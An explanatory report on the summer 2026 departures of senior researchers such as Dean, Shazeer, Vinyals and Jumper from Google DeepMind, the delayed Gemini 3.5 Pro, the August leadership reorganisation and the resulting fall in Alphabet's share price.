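# Departures from Google DeepMind in August 2026 and the hiring that followed

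## Who built Gemini and how the work was divided

Google DeepMind is the main AI laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot app, the AI answers in its search results and the AI services it sells to other companies. In the summer of 2026 several of its best-known researchers left for its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 August Alphabet reorganised the laboratory's leadership, and the same day four of Google's most senior engineers and researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left to found Discovery Loop. Three weeks later Google hired Barret Zoph, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as a vice president of research. How much Google lost depends largely on what the people who left had worked on.

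### The 2023 merger

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging two of its research groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google in 2014 for around $650 million, and continued to run it from London. Dean co-founded Google Brain within Google in the United States in 2011. OpenAI's ChatGPT had caught Google unprepared, according to Cai in *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, and Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind.

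Dean had a more technical reason for wanting it. In a May 2026 conversation among the Gemini leaders, published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled writing a half-page memo against the old arrangement. He argued that Google was dividing its best ideas and its computing power among teams that hardly worked together, when a really strong model would need all of that computing power. The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two groups.

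Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, assigned the top posts in a memo he and Hassabis published in *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the merged laboratory. Dean became chief scientist, reporting to Pichai, and took charge of the most important technical projects, beginning with the models that became Gemini. Hassabis (2023) wrote in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, whose team at DeepMind had built a program that learned to play Atari video games, would lead a new scientific board.

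In June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect while keeping him as the laboratory's chief technology officer, Reuters reported in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He reported to Pichai in the new job and to Hassabis in the old one. Google's staff profile, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, credits him with leading both the development of the models and their integration into products. In mid-2026 Hassabis was still chief executive, Kavukcuoglu chief technology officer and Dean chief scientist. Besides Gemini, the laboratory makes models for video, music and robots, and a family called Gemma that anyone can download.

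### The steps in building a model

A Gemini model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training means adjusting those numbers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, describes in some detail how that year's models were trained, and what Google has published about later models fits the same outline.

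**Computing infrastructure.** Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The team trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. Each chip processes its own share of the data, and all of them pool their corrections to the parameters before the next step begins. A single broken chip can therefore delay the rest, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. The team's software drops the faulty section and continues with fewer chips, which takes tens of seconds. Waiting for healthy machines used to take ten minutes or more.

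Chips that keep running but return wrong numbers are harder to catch. The software repeats any step with suspicious readings. It repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real corruption in 6% of those, or roughly one in every 6,700 steps overall.

**Pre-training** is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. At each point in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. Shazeer, one of Gemini's three technical leaders with Dean and Vinyals, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that predicting the next token had struck him as "the best problem in the world" because it is simple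 to state and has almost unlimited training data.

The team still has to choose the data. It uses web pages, computer code, images, audio and video, filters out poor material and removes duplicates. According to gdymind's notes from a question-and-answer session with the Gemini team, a speaker described pre-training as a zero-sum game, in which more of one kind of data leaves less room for the others.

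The smaller models, sold as Flash, learn partly by distillation, in which a small "student" network trains to imitate the predictions of a large "teacher".

**Post-training** turns a pre-trained model, which continues text, into an assistant or agent. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pre-trained model may well continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. The team first shows the model many examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers "Paris". It also collects people's preferences between pairs of answers and trains a separate reward model to predict them. Later training then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

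**Reinforcement learning** is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever earns a higher reward. For example, the model might write eight repairs for a faulty program, two of which pass the program's tests. Training then makes the choices that led to those two more likely. Engineers call a reward like this verifiable because a computer can check it without human judgment. For Gemini 2.5, the team gave reinforcement learning more computing power than before and used it to train the models to "think", or work through a problem at length before answering.

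**Evaluation.** Tests run throughout training and after it. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), specialists from outside the model team also try to provoke harmful behaviour, and ethics and safety reviews take place before release. In computer security tests, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set. These results crossed the laboratory's alert threshold, but the laboratory concluded that the model had not reached the level of danger defined in its safety rules.

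Google releases a finished model through its chatbot app, search engine and cloud services, often after trials with partner companies. One round of pre-training can serve several releases. For example, Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) on Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. Work on different generations also overlaps. In July 2026, partners were testing Gemini 3.5 Pro while Gemini 4 was already in pre-training, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). A researcher who left that summer could have finished most of his work on Gemini 3.5 Pro but barely started on Gemini 4, so the quality of the next release is weak evidence of how much his departure set Google back.

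### Where the judgement of a few people counts

Some of this work no longer depends much on any one person. For instance, software now handles most broken chips, and the Gemini Team has published how it does so. Senior judgement matters more when a choice is expensive and there is little evidence to support it.

Chip design is the clearest case, because a chip takes years to develop. Dean told Patel that when Google planned its first TPU, nobody was quite sure that a neural network would still work with its numbers rounded to eight bits. There was some early evidence that it might, and Google built the whole chip around eight-bit numbers. Shazeer added that the usual division of labour would never have produced such a decision. Researchers dislike rounding because it adds risk, and they will say so if chip designers ask what they want. Somebody has to understand both research and chip design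 well enough to see that the gain in speed is worth the trouble.

Another such point comes just before a large training run. Shazeer said that a researcher first tries an idea on a small model, ideally within a day, and the team then tests promising ideas at larger scale and combines the successful ones. He told Patel that improvements that work separately fail to work together half the time. Dean gave the example of a better way of handling video that might interact badly with a change in how the model updates its parameters. Shazeer noted that every researcher wants his own invention included, but the team cannot test every combination at full size, and each addition makes the system slower and riskier to change.

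Bugs in large training runs can also go unnoticed, because neural networks tolerate errors so well that a bug may only make the model slightly worse. Shazeer listed bad data and excessive rounding of numbers among the possible causes. Engineers probably learn where to look first mostly by seeing earlier runs fail.

Evaluating models takes the same kind of experience. Vinyals said in the May 2026 conversation that it was still very hard to find tests whose results match what users think of a model, and to keep the test questions out of the training data. Google DeepMind relies partly on its experts' opinions to assess the most serious dangers. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro lists "internal expert judgement" among its sources for working out how the model might help someone build a weapon.

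Much of this knowledge never reaches a manual, and part of it passes in conversation. Dean described a kitchen area with about 50 desks at Google's Californian offices, where people hear that a colleague has already tried their idea. He also guessed that he belonged to 120 chat rooms about Gemini. Google keeps the chat logs when someone leaves, but it may lose the memory of which results in them turned out to matter. Google also has good reason to publish little. When Vinyals began to explain how distillation had changed since the original paper, Dean interrupted, only half joking, with "Don't tell!"

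The importance of the few people at the top is easy to overstate. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a rough summary of a podcast with one of the pre-training leads, puts the number of researchers involved at 200, and they must hold much of the unwritten knowledge. Experiments also settle many arguments. "Reality is a great way to get people to agree," Shazeer said. Kavukcuoglu called the group of four one of the most important reasons for Gemini's success, but he was speaking on Google's own podcast with the other three present.

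### The technical co-leads and two colleagues

As Gemini's technical co-leads, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer shared responsibility for the models' technical direction. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, Kavukcuoglu said that Dean concentrated on hardware and Shazeer on model design, while Vinyals had moved from models to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Dean was then spending much of his time on the chips that would run future models. Kavukcuoglu himself oversaw the overall direction and the fit with Google's products.

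Dean joined Google in 1999. With Ghemawat he created MapReduce, a system that splits a huge computation into pieces, runs them on many machines at once and combines the results. It became standard inside Google and inspired widely used free software outside it. Dean's page on his own career, *Jeffrey Dean*, also lists early work on the TPU and on Pathways, the software that coordinates thousands of chips and that Google still uses to train Gemini.

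Vinyals joined Google Brain from a doctorate after Dean phoned him, in about 2012 by Dean's account. In 2014 he, Le and Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, published a method called sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network reads one string of words, condenses it into numbers and writes out another string from them. The paper was about translating English into French, but its general method spread far beyond translation. Cai credits it with establishing that more pre-training data would greatly improve AI systems, which is generous given the paper's narrow subject. Vinyals later worked at DeepMind on AlphaStar, which used reinforcement learning to reach the top rank of human players at the video game StarCraft II.

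Shazeer joined Google in 2000, and Dean mentored him. In 2017 he co-invented the Transformer, the network design behind Gemini and its main rivals. The same year, he, Dean, Le and other colleagues published a form of the "mixture of experts", which Gemini also uses. In this design, only part of the network works on any given token, so a model can grow without a matching rise in the computation needed to run it. Shazeer left Google, returned in 2024 and went to OpenAI in June 2026, making Dean and Vinyals the last two co-leads.

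These works explain why the departures made headlines, but they are a poor measure of the loss, because Google published them years ago and its competitors use them freely. In 2026, Google stood to lose its leaders' current work on future chips, agents and the design of the next models.

Ghemawat and Le were not co-leads. Ghemawat has been Dean's closest collaborator for most of their time at Google, and the two shared a major computing prize in 2012. He also helped build the Google File System, which stores very large files across many machines. Ghemawat and Dean were the only two people at Google with the rank of Senior Fellow, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, in *突发，Jeff Dean离职创业！谷歌股价应声蒸发1.34万亿* (2026). Le was a founding member of Google Brain and led its best-known early experiment, in which a network picked out cats in unlabelled YouTube videos. He later co-authored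 the work on chain-of-thought prompting, which found that large models solve more problems when they write out the intermediate steps. This was an early form of the "thinking" that Google now trains into Gemini.

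## Departures and a delayed model, June and July 2026

Researchers were already leaving Google DeepMind before the summer. David Silver, who pioneered reinforcement learning there, left earlier in 2026 after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2026). The June departures alarmed investors more because well-known researchers went straight to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Google was trying to match.

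### Noam Shazeer's return and second exit

Shazeer had left Google once before. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, had helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. Shazeer quit in 2021 because Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product, according to Kahn in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (2026). He and De Freitas then founded Character.AI, a chatbot start-up that quickly became popular.

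Google brought Shazeer and De Freitas back in August 2024, according to exchange4media's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (2026). As part of the deal, Google licensed Character.AI's technology, reportedly for $2.7 billion, and also hired part of their research team. Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to Kahn.

About 22 months later, on Wednesday 17 June 2026, Shazeer, by then a vice president of engineering as well as a technical co-lead of Gemini, announced that he would join OpenAI. Reuters reported in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026) that it was not clear when he would leave Google. Shazeer called it "a difficult decision to move on" and praised his colleagues, as Moyo reported in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied "Only took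 10 years" and said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began.

Huxiu's *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, announced that Shazeer would head its research on model design, his speciality at Google.

He gave no public reason for leaving. Huxiu speculated that he left because of Google's layers of approval, which had frustrated him in 2021. Current and former employees did tell Kahn that the laboratory was still bureaucratic and risk-averse. Kahn doubted that money was the main motive for someone already so rich.

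### John Jumper and two AlphaFold colleagues

John Jumper, a vice president and engineering fellow at Google DeepMind, announced on Friday 19 June that he was leaving for Anthropic after nearly nine years. He had led the work on AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for it. In his announcement, Jumper gave thanks but no reason for leaving, and Anthropic did not say what job he would do, according to 听雨 (2026), in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*.

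Jumper was known for his work in biology, but he had lately been working on Gemini. Earlier in 2026 he and another AlphaFold researcher, Jonas Adler, moved to Code Strike, a team Google had set up to improve its models' programming, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Over the previous year the laboratory had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other projects, and nearly a quarter of those who had worked there full time had left the company.

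Pushmeet Kohli, who leads the laboratory's scientific work, told the Financial Times that for nine years the laboratory had organised projects around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal, and that "the strategy has evolved". The laboratory was now also building general systems on top of Gemini to help scientists in many fields.

This may have made Anthropic more attractive to Jumper. Kahn, a journalist who had interviewed him several times, thought he would leave only for a better scientific opportunity, and Anthropic was expanding its work in biology. This explanation relies on Kahn's judgment of Jumper's character, and Jumper has not confirmed it.

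On 24 June Bloomberg reported that Adler and Alexander Pritzel, a third AlphaFold researcher, also planned to join Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Adler had worked on AI coding and Pritzel on pre-training, McCann noted in *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* (2026). Within eight days the public had learned that Gemini was losing one of its three technical co-leads, two members of its coding team and a senior pre-training researcher.

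Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on Monday 22 June, which Kahn attributed to the news about Shazeer and Jumper. Hassabis played down the departures in an on-stage interview at the Cannes Lions festival, saying that Google had "by far the biggest and broadest research bench" of any laboratory, as Albergotti reported in *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* (2026). A broad bench makes people easier to replace, but Google still has to find someone who can do a co-lead's particular job.

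### A resignation over the Pentagon, and other motives

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, also resigned in June, citing Google's April agreement to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider because they feared the military would use the models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to win Dean's support, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

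Others said publicly that they had resigned over the contract, and unnamed employees said it often came up in exit interviews, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google disputed that it was losing many people over the contract. The contract is a poor explanation for Shazeer's move, since OpenAI had signed a similar one. Anthropic's refusal to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance may have drawn some people there, but Jumper did not mention it.

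Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former one, who gave more ordinary explanations. Rivals were offering a lot of money, and staff were tired of being behind. Some also wanted to join OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that Alphabet's shares have less room to multiply in value because the company has been public for years. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff.

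One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said that people burn out when the crisis never ends. These accounts are better evidence of the mood in the laboratory than of why any one person left, because the employees were mostly guessing at their colleagues' motives.

### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google sells its larger and more capable models under the name Pro. On 19 May, at its annual developer conference, it released Gemini 3.5 Flash and announced that it was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally. The company said it looked "forward to rolling it out next month", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*. Google did not release the model in June, and Nolan reported that it then missed a second release date in mid-July.

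On 16 July Bloomberg, citing ten current and former employees, reported that the model was months behind schedule because it had fallen short of internal goals for coding. June had ended only about two weeks earlier, so the delay was presumably measured from an earlier plan. Many people had expected the model at the May conference, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, which summarises the Bloomberg report.

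In late June, Google changed the data used to train Gemini, hoping to make it better at programming, but one of Bloomberg's sources called the results disappointing. Google's spokesperson said only that the company was testing 3.5 Pro with partners, and gave no new date.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google had discarded candidate versions of the Pro model because they did not improve enough on Flash (cited in Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). Flash models were also easier to improve because they take less computing power to modify. Several teams could try different approaches at once, while each attempt at a better Pro model used more of the scarce computing power.

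The weakness in coding went back about a year. An engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and beating OpenAI at chatbots, while its rivals were working on agentic coding, in which a model writes software, runs it and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. An employee who had worked on model training gave Axios much the same account.

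Pichai admitted in May that Google was "a bit behind" in this area. According to Search Engine Journal, he blamed this on Google's lack of a coding product that developers used as widely as those of its competitors. Such a product gives its maker data on what programmers ask for and where the model fails, which can help train the next version.

Google's organisation made it harder to catch up. Google DeepMind, the cloud division and the Android team were each building coding tools for developers. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was pressing for faster progress but ran into rival factions. Some engineers also believed that people should still write the important code. Kavukcuoglu was trying to unite the company's internal tools, and Google DeepMind formed a new team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud to work on the problem.

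While 3.5 Pro was late, Google released three smaller models on 21 July, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and that month it also released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which helps robots reason about physical tasks, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026). Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that 3.6 Flash was the strongest model Google had released. It ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his company's overall index. Gemini 3 had briefly led the field in late 2025.

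When Google reorganised its AI division on 5 August, Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased.

### Did the departures cause the delay?

There is little evidence that the departures delayed the model, and the order of events suggests that the main problem came first. On 21 April, eight weeks before Shazeer's announcement, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described Google's leaders as anxious about coding tools. Staff were using 3.5 Pro internally by 19 May, so its basic design and most of its pre-training were probably complete. Shazeer and Pritzel would have mattered most at those stages.

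The case is stronger for Jumper and Adler, whose departures may well have lengthened the delay. They belonged to the team responsible for the ability that was holding the model back, and news of their departures came in the same month as the disappointing change to the training data. Still, none of the employees whom Nolan and Axios quoted blamed the departures. They pointed to the earlier neglect of coding and to low morale.

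Several people described the opposite effect, saying that Google's poor position drove researchers away. Former employees told Bloomberg that frustration with it was a major reason for leaving. This probably explains some of the exits, but the missed deadline cannot explain those of Shazeer and Jumper, who announced their moves while the June target was still in place. They may have known from internal tests that the model was in trouble.

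Morale could also connect the departures and the delay. Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that poor morale was contributing to late releases, and losing admired colleagues is unlikely to have improved it. Google denied that morale was affecting its models. Google's weakness in coding probably both delayed the model and made rivals more attractive to its staff, and the departures then made the model somewhat harder to finish.

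### Alphabet's second quarter

Meanwhile, Alphabet's business was growing quickly. Its second-quarter results, published on 22 July, showed cloud revenue of $24.8 billion, up 82% on a year earlier. Amazon's cloud business grew by 37% and Microsoft's Azure by 43%, according to *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (李, 2026), which draws on a CNBC report.

This growth was expensive. Alphabet forecast capital spending of up to $205 billion for the year, mainly on items such as data centres and chips; Axios put the figure at $190 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, turned negative for the first time.

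Much of the cloud growth did not depend on the best model. Pichai credited demand for AI infrastructure, including Google's own TPU chips, as well as for its AI products. Customers were also using Gemini more. According to Shao, the text and other data they ran through Google's models rose from 16 billion to about 22 billion tokens a minute in one quarter.

This demand may have made life harder for the researchers. Google told investors it was short of computing capacity, and its own engineers often hit limits when they tried to use AI in their work, as The Next Web reported. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore recruiting from a company that had plenty of customers but whose staff had to compete with each other for computing power.

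## 5 August 2026: the reorganisation and Google's announcement

On Wednesday 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to the staff of Google DeepMind, and Google published the two messages together as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis was stepping down as chief executive, a post he had held since the 2023 merger, and Kavukcuoglu was taking charge of the laboratory. Near the end of his memo, Pichai said that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a company with Ghemawat.

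The news broke at the end of the working day in London. Nolan reported that the news about Dean came minutes after the news about Hassabis, and that staff in the London office were shocked. They asked whether the change was a promotion or a demotion for Hassabis, and some wondered whether he would eventually leave the company. Most of the laboratory's employees learned of the reorganisation only as it became public, Cai reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

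Both messages were cheerful. Pichai praised the demand for the Flash models and wrote that the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Hassabis praised the progress on Gemini 4. Neither mentioned the flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was overdue.

### Who decides what

| | Before 5 August | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few direct reports; still head of Isomorphic Labs |
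| Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, under Hassabis; Google's chief AI architect, under Pichai | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, under Pichai; still chief AI architect |
| Dean | Chief scientist and a technical co-lead of Gemini | Left Google |

As chief executive, Hassabis had formal authority over the whole laboratory. This included the team behind the Gemini app, which Google moved under him in an October 2024 reshuffle announced in *The AI opportunity*.

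Hassabis's new posts carry much less authority. Alphabet created the title of chief scientist for him, and a spokesperson told Cai that he would work on research and strategy related to the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society. AGI means, roughly, AI that is as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. Pichai wrote that Hassabis would advise the laboratory on its models and research, so someone else will make the decisions.

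That person is Kavukcuoglu. He has the final say on major decisions at Google DeepMind, a Google spokesperson told Cai. Pichai put him in charge of four things in particular:

- **Gemini models.** Kavukcuoglu oversees their development, including that of Gemini 4. Some headlines presented Gemini 4 as a new assignment, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) he was already leading it.
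- **Frontier research.** He decides and Hassabis advises. Google also has research teams outside the laboratory, under a different senior vice president, James Manyika.
- **The Gemini app.** Josh Woodward runs it, now under Kavukcuoglu.
- **Developer products.** These too come under Kavukcuoglu. Woodward's title in Google's *Featured authors*, a list of its executives, now includes AI Studio, where programmers try out Gemini models. It did not in the May version of the list.

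Pichai did not name a new chief technology officer or anyone to take over Dean's work.

Some employees saw a further loss of influence for the laboratory because Hassabis had been a chief executive and his successor, Kavukcuoglu, was only a senior vice president, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Kavukcuoglu had held that rank since June 2025, when Pichai made him chief AI architect, as Reuters reported at the time. In August he gained control of the laboratory, with no chief executive between him and Pichai.

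Three engineers told Nolan that Google was absorbing the laboratory into the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend." A Google spokesperson replied that the laboratory would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Some evidence for the engineers' view soon came from a meeting of the whole laboratory on 6 August. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several non-technical teams were moving into Google's corporate structure but that day-to-day work would stay the same, two sources told Cai. Losing those teams makes the laboratory more dependent on Google for everything other than research, though it does not directly reduce the laboratory's freedom to choose what to research.

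### How much had already changed

Martin Peers argued in The Information that the day's news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu had already been running the laboratory day to day. There is good evidence that this was true of Gemini. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over model development more than a year earlier. Two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. Hassabis wrote in his own note that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while".

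If so, making the arrangement official might still help. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer quoted in The Week's *Google*, thought there had been "too many cooks in the kitchen" and that the change would remove some of the infighting and bureaucracy behind Google's many half-finished chat apps and coding projects.

Power had also started moving to California earlier. Kavukcuoglu moved there from London in 2025 and now leads Gemini from a desk beside Sergey Brin's, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*, which summarises a Financial Times report. One of Cai's sources said that some leaders in London had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction since then.

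Google's spokesperson told Nolan that power was not moving to the company's headquarters in Mountain View, and pointed out that Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London. This is a weak rebuttal, because the leaders can all stay in London while Kavukcuoglu makes the main decisions about Gemini in California.

Brin's authority is hard to define. He has no executive title, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned him. But he told hundreds of employees at a meeting in April that the laboratory had to move faster, and he had backed Kavukcuoglu's rise, according to Cai. One source said Brin used his standing as a co-founder to steer resources towards projects he cared about, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about his role.

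The reorganisation probably matters more for research that has little to do with Gemini. Under Hassabis the laboratory had pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals. Three people told Cai that some staff under the departing leaders, who included Dean and Vinyals, had unusual freedom to work on things other than training Gemini. Google did not immediately tell those staff what would happen to their teams. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu wrote that his "primary focus" was the clearest possible path to delivering the plans for Gemini, which is unlikely to have reassured them.

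The change of leader could also affect how computing power is divided. Google DeepMind and the cloud division compete for a limited supply of TPU chips, and senior people in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension, according to Cai. Kavukcuoglu had been their main contact at the laboratory since before he moved to California. They presumably hoped he would be more willing than Hassabis to put paying customers first, which might leave researchers with fewer chips.

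### Two names in the memo, four on the website

Pichai named two people who were leaving, Dean and Ghemawat, in both his memo and a post on X. The website of their company, Discovery Loop, went live the same day and listed four founders: Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le (Constantin, 2026, *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*).

Pichai left Vinyals out of his memo, though he did not write that only two people were leaving. Vinyals, unlike Ghemawat, was a co-lead of Gemini, so someone who read only the memo would have underestimated what the Gemini team was losing. Hassabis did not mention any departures. Two of Gemini's leads left that day, but he assured staff that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu "and the leads".

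The omission may have been innocent. Pichai was paying tribute to two of Google's longest-serving engineers, and he may have thought that the others could announce their own plans, as Vinyals did in a farewell post on X. Or he may not have wanted to draw attention to the loss of another Gemini leader while he was presenting the new head of the laboratory. Nothing Google has published shows which explanation is right. *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026), an article on Investing.com, reports that the Wall Street Journal named all four founders around midday in New York, so the omission cannot have misled investors for long.

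The headline on Constantin's article said that both of Gemini's co-leads had quit. There had been three in the spring, but "both" was correct on the day because Shazeer had announced his move in June. Vinyals described himself on X as "Gemini co-lead", and Dean's LinkedIn page gave his job as "Gemini overall co-technical lead". "Both" also fits the team's early history, since Cai calls Dean and Vinyals the two original technical co-leads. But the headline understates the loss, because all three co-leads had announced within seven weeks that they were leaving.

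Peter J. Liu, a former Google employee, made the loss sound larger when he wrote that "the Gemini leadership left," in a since-deleted post quoted by Axios. But Kavukcuoglu, who had been above the co-leads for more than a year, stayed. Dean may also have mattered less to the current models than his title suggests. A colleague of Peers at The Information had heard gossip from inside Google that Dean had become less central to Gemini, which fits with how much time he was spending on future chips.

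### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares dropped sharply just after midday in New York, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Dean was leaving. At 12:17, Investing.com reported a fall of 5.4%, the largest in any report from that day. By 12:25 the shares had recovered slightly to $360.04, down 4.08%, according to the midday edition of Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). They barely moved for the rest of the day, and the closing edition lists them at $360.13, down $15.22 or 4.05%.

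Another reported figure, a fall of 4.03% to $362.43, is also right. Alphabet has two kinds of listed share: class A, which comes with a vote, and class C, which does not. Briefing.com's prices are for class C. Class A closed at about $362, as Raghunath (2026), in *Alphabet Stock Tumbles Following Major AI Reshuffle and Executive Departure*, noted. Both classes lost $15.22, according to Stock Focus Report's *After the Bell*, but class A had started the day at a slightly higher price:

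- Class A: 15.22 ÷ 377.65 = 4.03%
- Class C: 15.22 ÷ 375.35 = 4.05%

Some articles report a fall of around 5%. Fortune published one of them, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), more than an hour before trading ended.

The market as a whole explains little of Alphabet's fall, so the news about Google's AI leaders may have caused some of it. Alphabet fell clearly more than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, which lost 0.2%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies in it and lost 0.8%. It also fell clearly more than Amazon, which lost 1.7%, and Microsoft, which Newsday (2026) reports was down 1.1%.

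The 13.6% fall in SpaceX's shares on 5 August is a more serious complication, because Alphabet owned about 5% of the company in June, according to Kaohoon International's *Alphabet Sinks 5% Following AI Talent Loss and SpaceX Investment Decline*. But between 12:25 and the close, SpaceX fell about another 6%, from $115.44 to $108.27, while Alphabet's price hardly changed. The stake therefore probably explains only a small part of Alphabet's drop, and the timing suggests that the news from Google was the main cause.

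Neither the timing nor the size of the $15.22 fall shows which piece of Google news caused it, though. Investing.com's article covered both Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of role. Briefing.com attributed the fall to Dean's departure, while Stock Focus Report attributed it to Hassabis's change of role. Investors may well have taken the two together as a sign of trouble.

The fall in Alphabet's share price is an even poorer measure of the damage to Gemini, because the price reflects what investors expect from all of the company's businesses, including search, advertising and cloud computing. It also moves mainly on news that surprises investors, and they already knew that Shazeer had left and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. They could not know what Vinyals was working on or who could take it over.

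Alphabet's share price drop in June, after the news about Shazeer and Jumper, was bigger, although Kaohoon International blamed it partly on SpaceX. The shares also lost about 7% in late July, after Alphabet raised its spending plans without giving a date for its new model, according to iFeng's *谷歌AI一夜巨震，Gemini换帅，首席科学家带三个大牛出走创业* (2026).

### Why Hassabis gave up the job

Hassabis's explanation was that AGI "is close at hand". He wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" and to help make sure the next steps went well for humanity. He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, because he considers improving human health the most important use of AI.

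Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had "been long discussing" such a role, and that Hassabis was already spending much of his time on work outside the company. Google did not connect the change with the delayed model, and a spokesperson told Axios that the change had nothing to do with Dean's departure. Alphabet gave Cai no details about what prompted the two moves or why they came on the same day.

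Most reporters attributed the reorganisation to Google's need for products. Cai recalled that some people who had worked with Hassabis told Reuters in 2025 that he often put science ahead of making money for Google. Three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize a business objective for DeepMind. Others said he had opposed projects that might have brought in revenue or helped Google compete in AI. His allies at the company rejected this account. Leaders in the cloud division were pleased that Kavukcuoglu was taking over because they expected him to steer Gemini more towards products.

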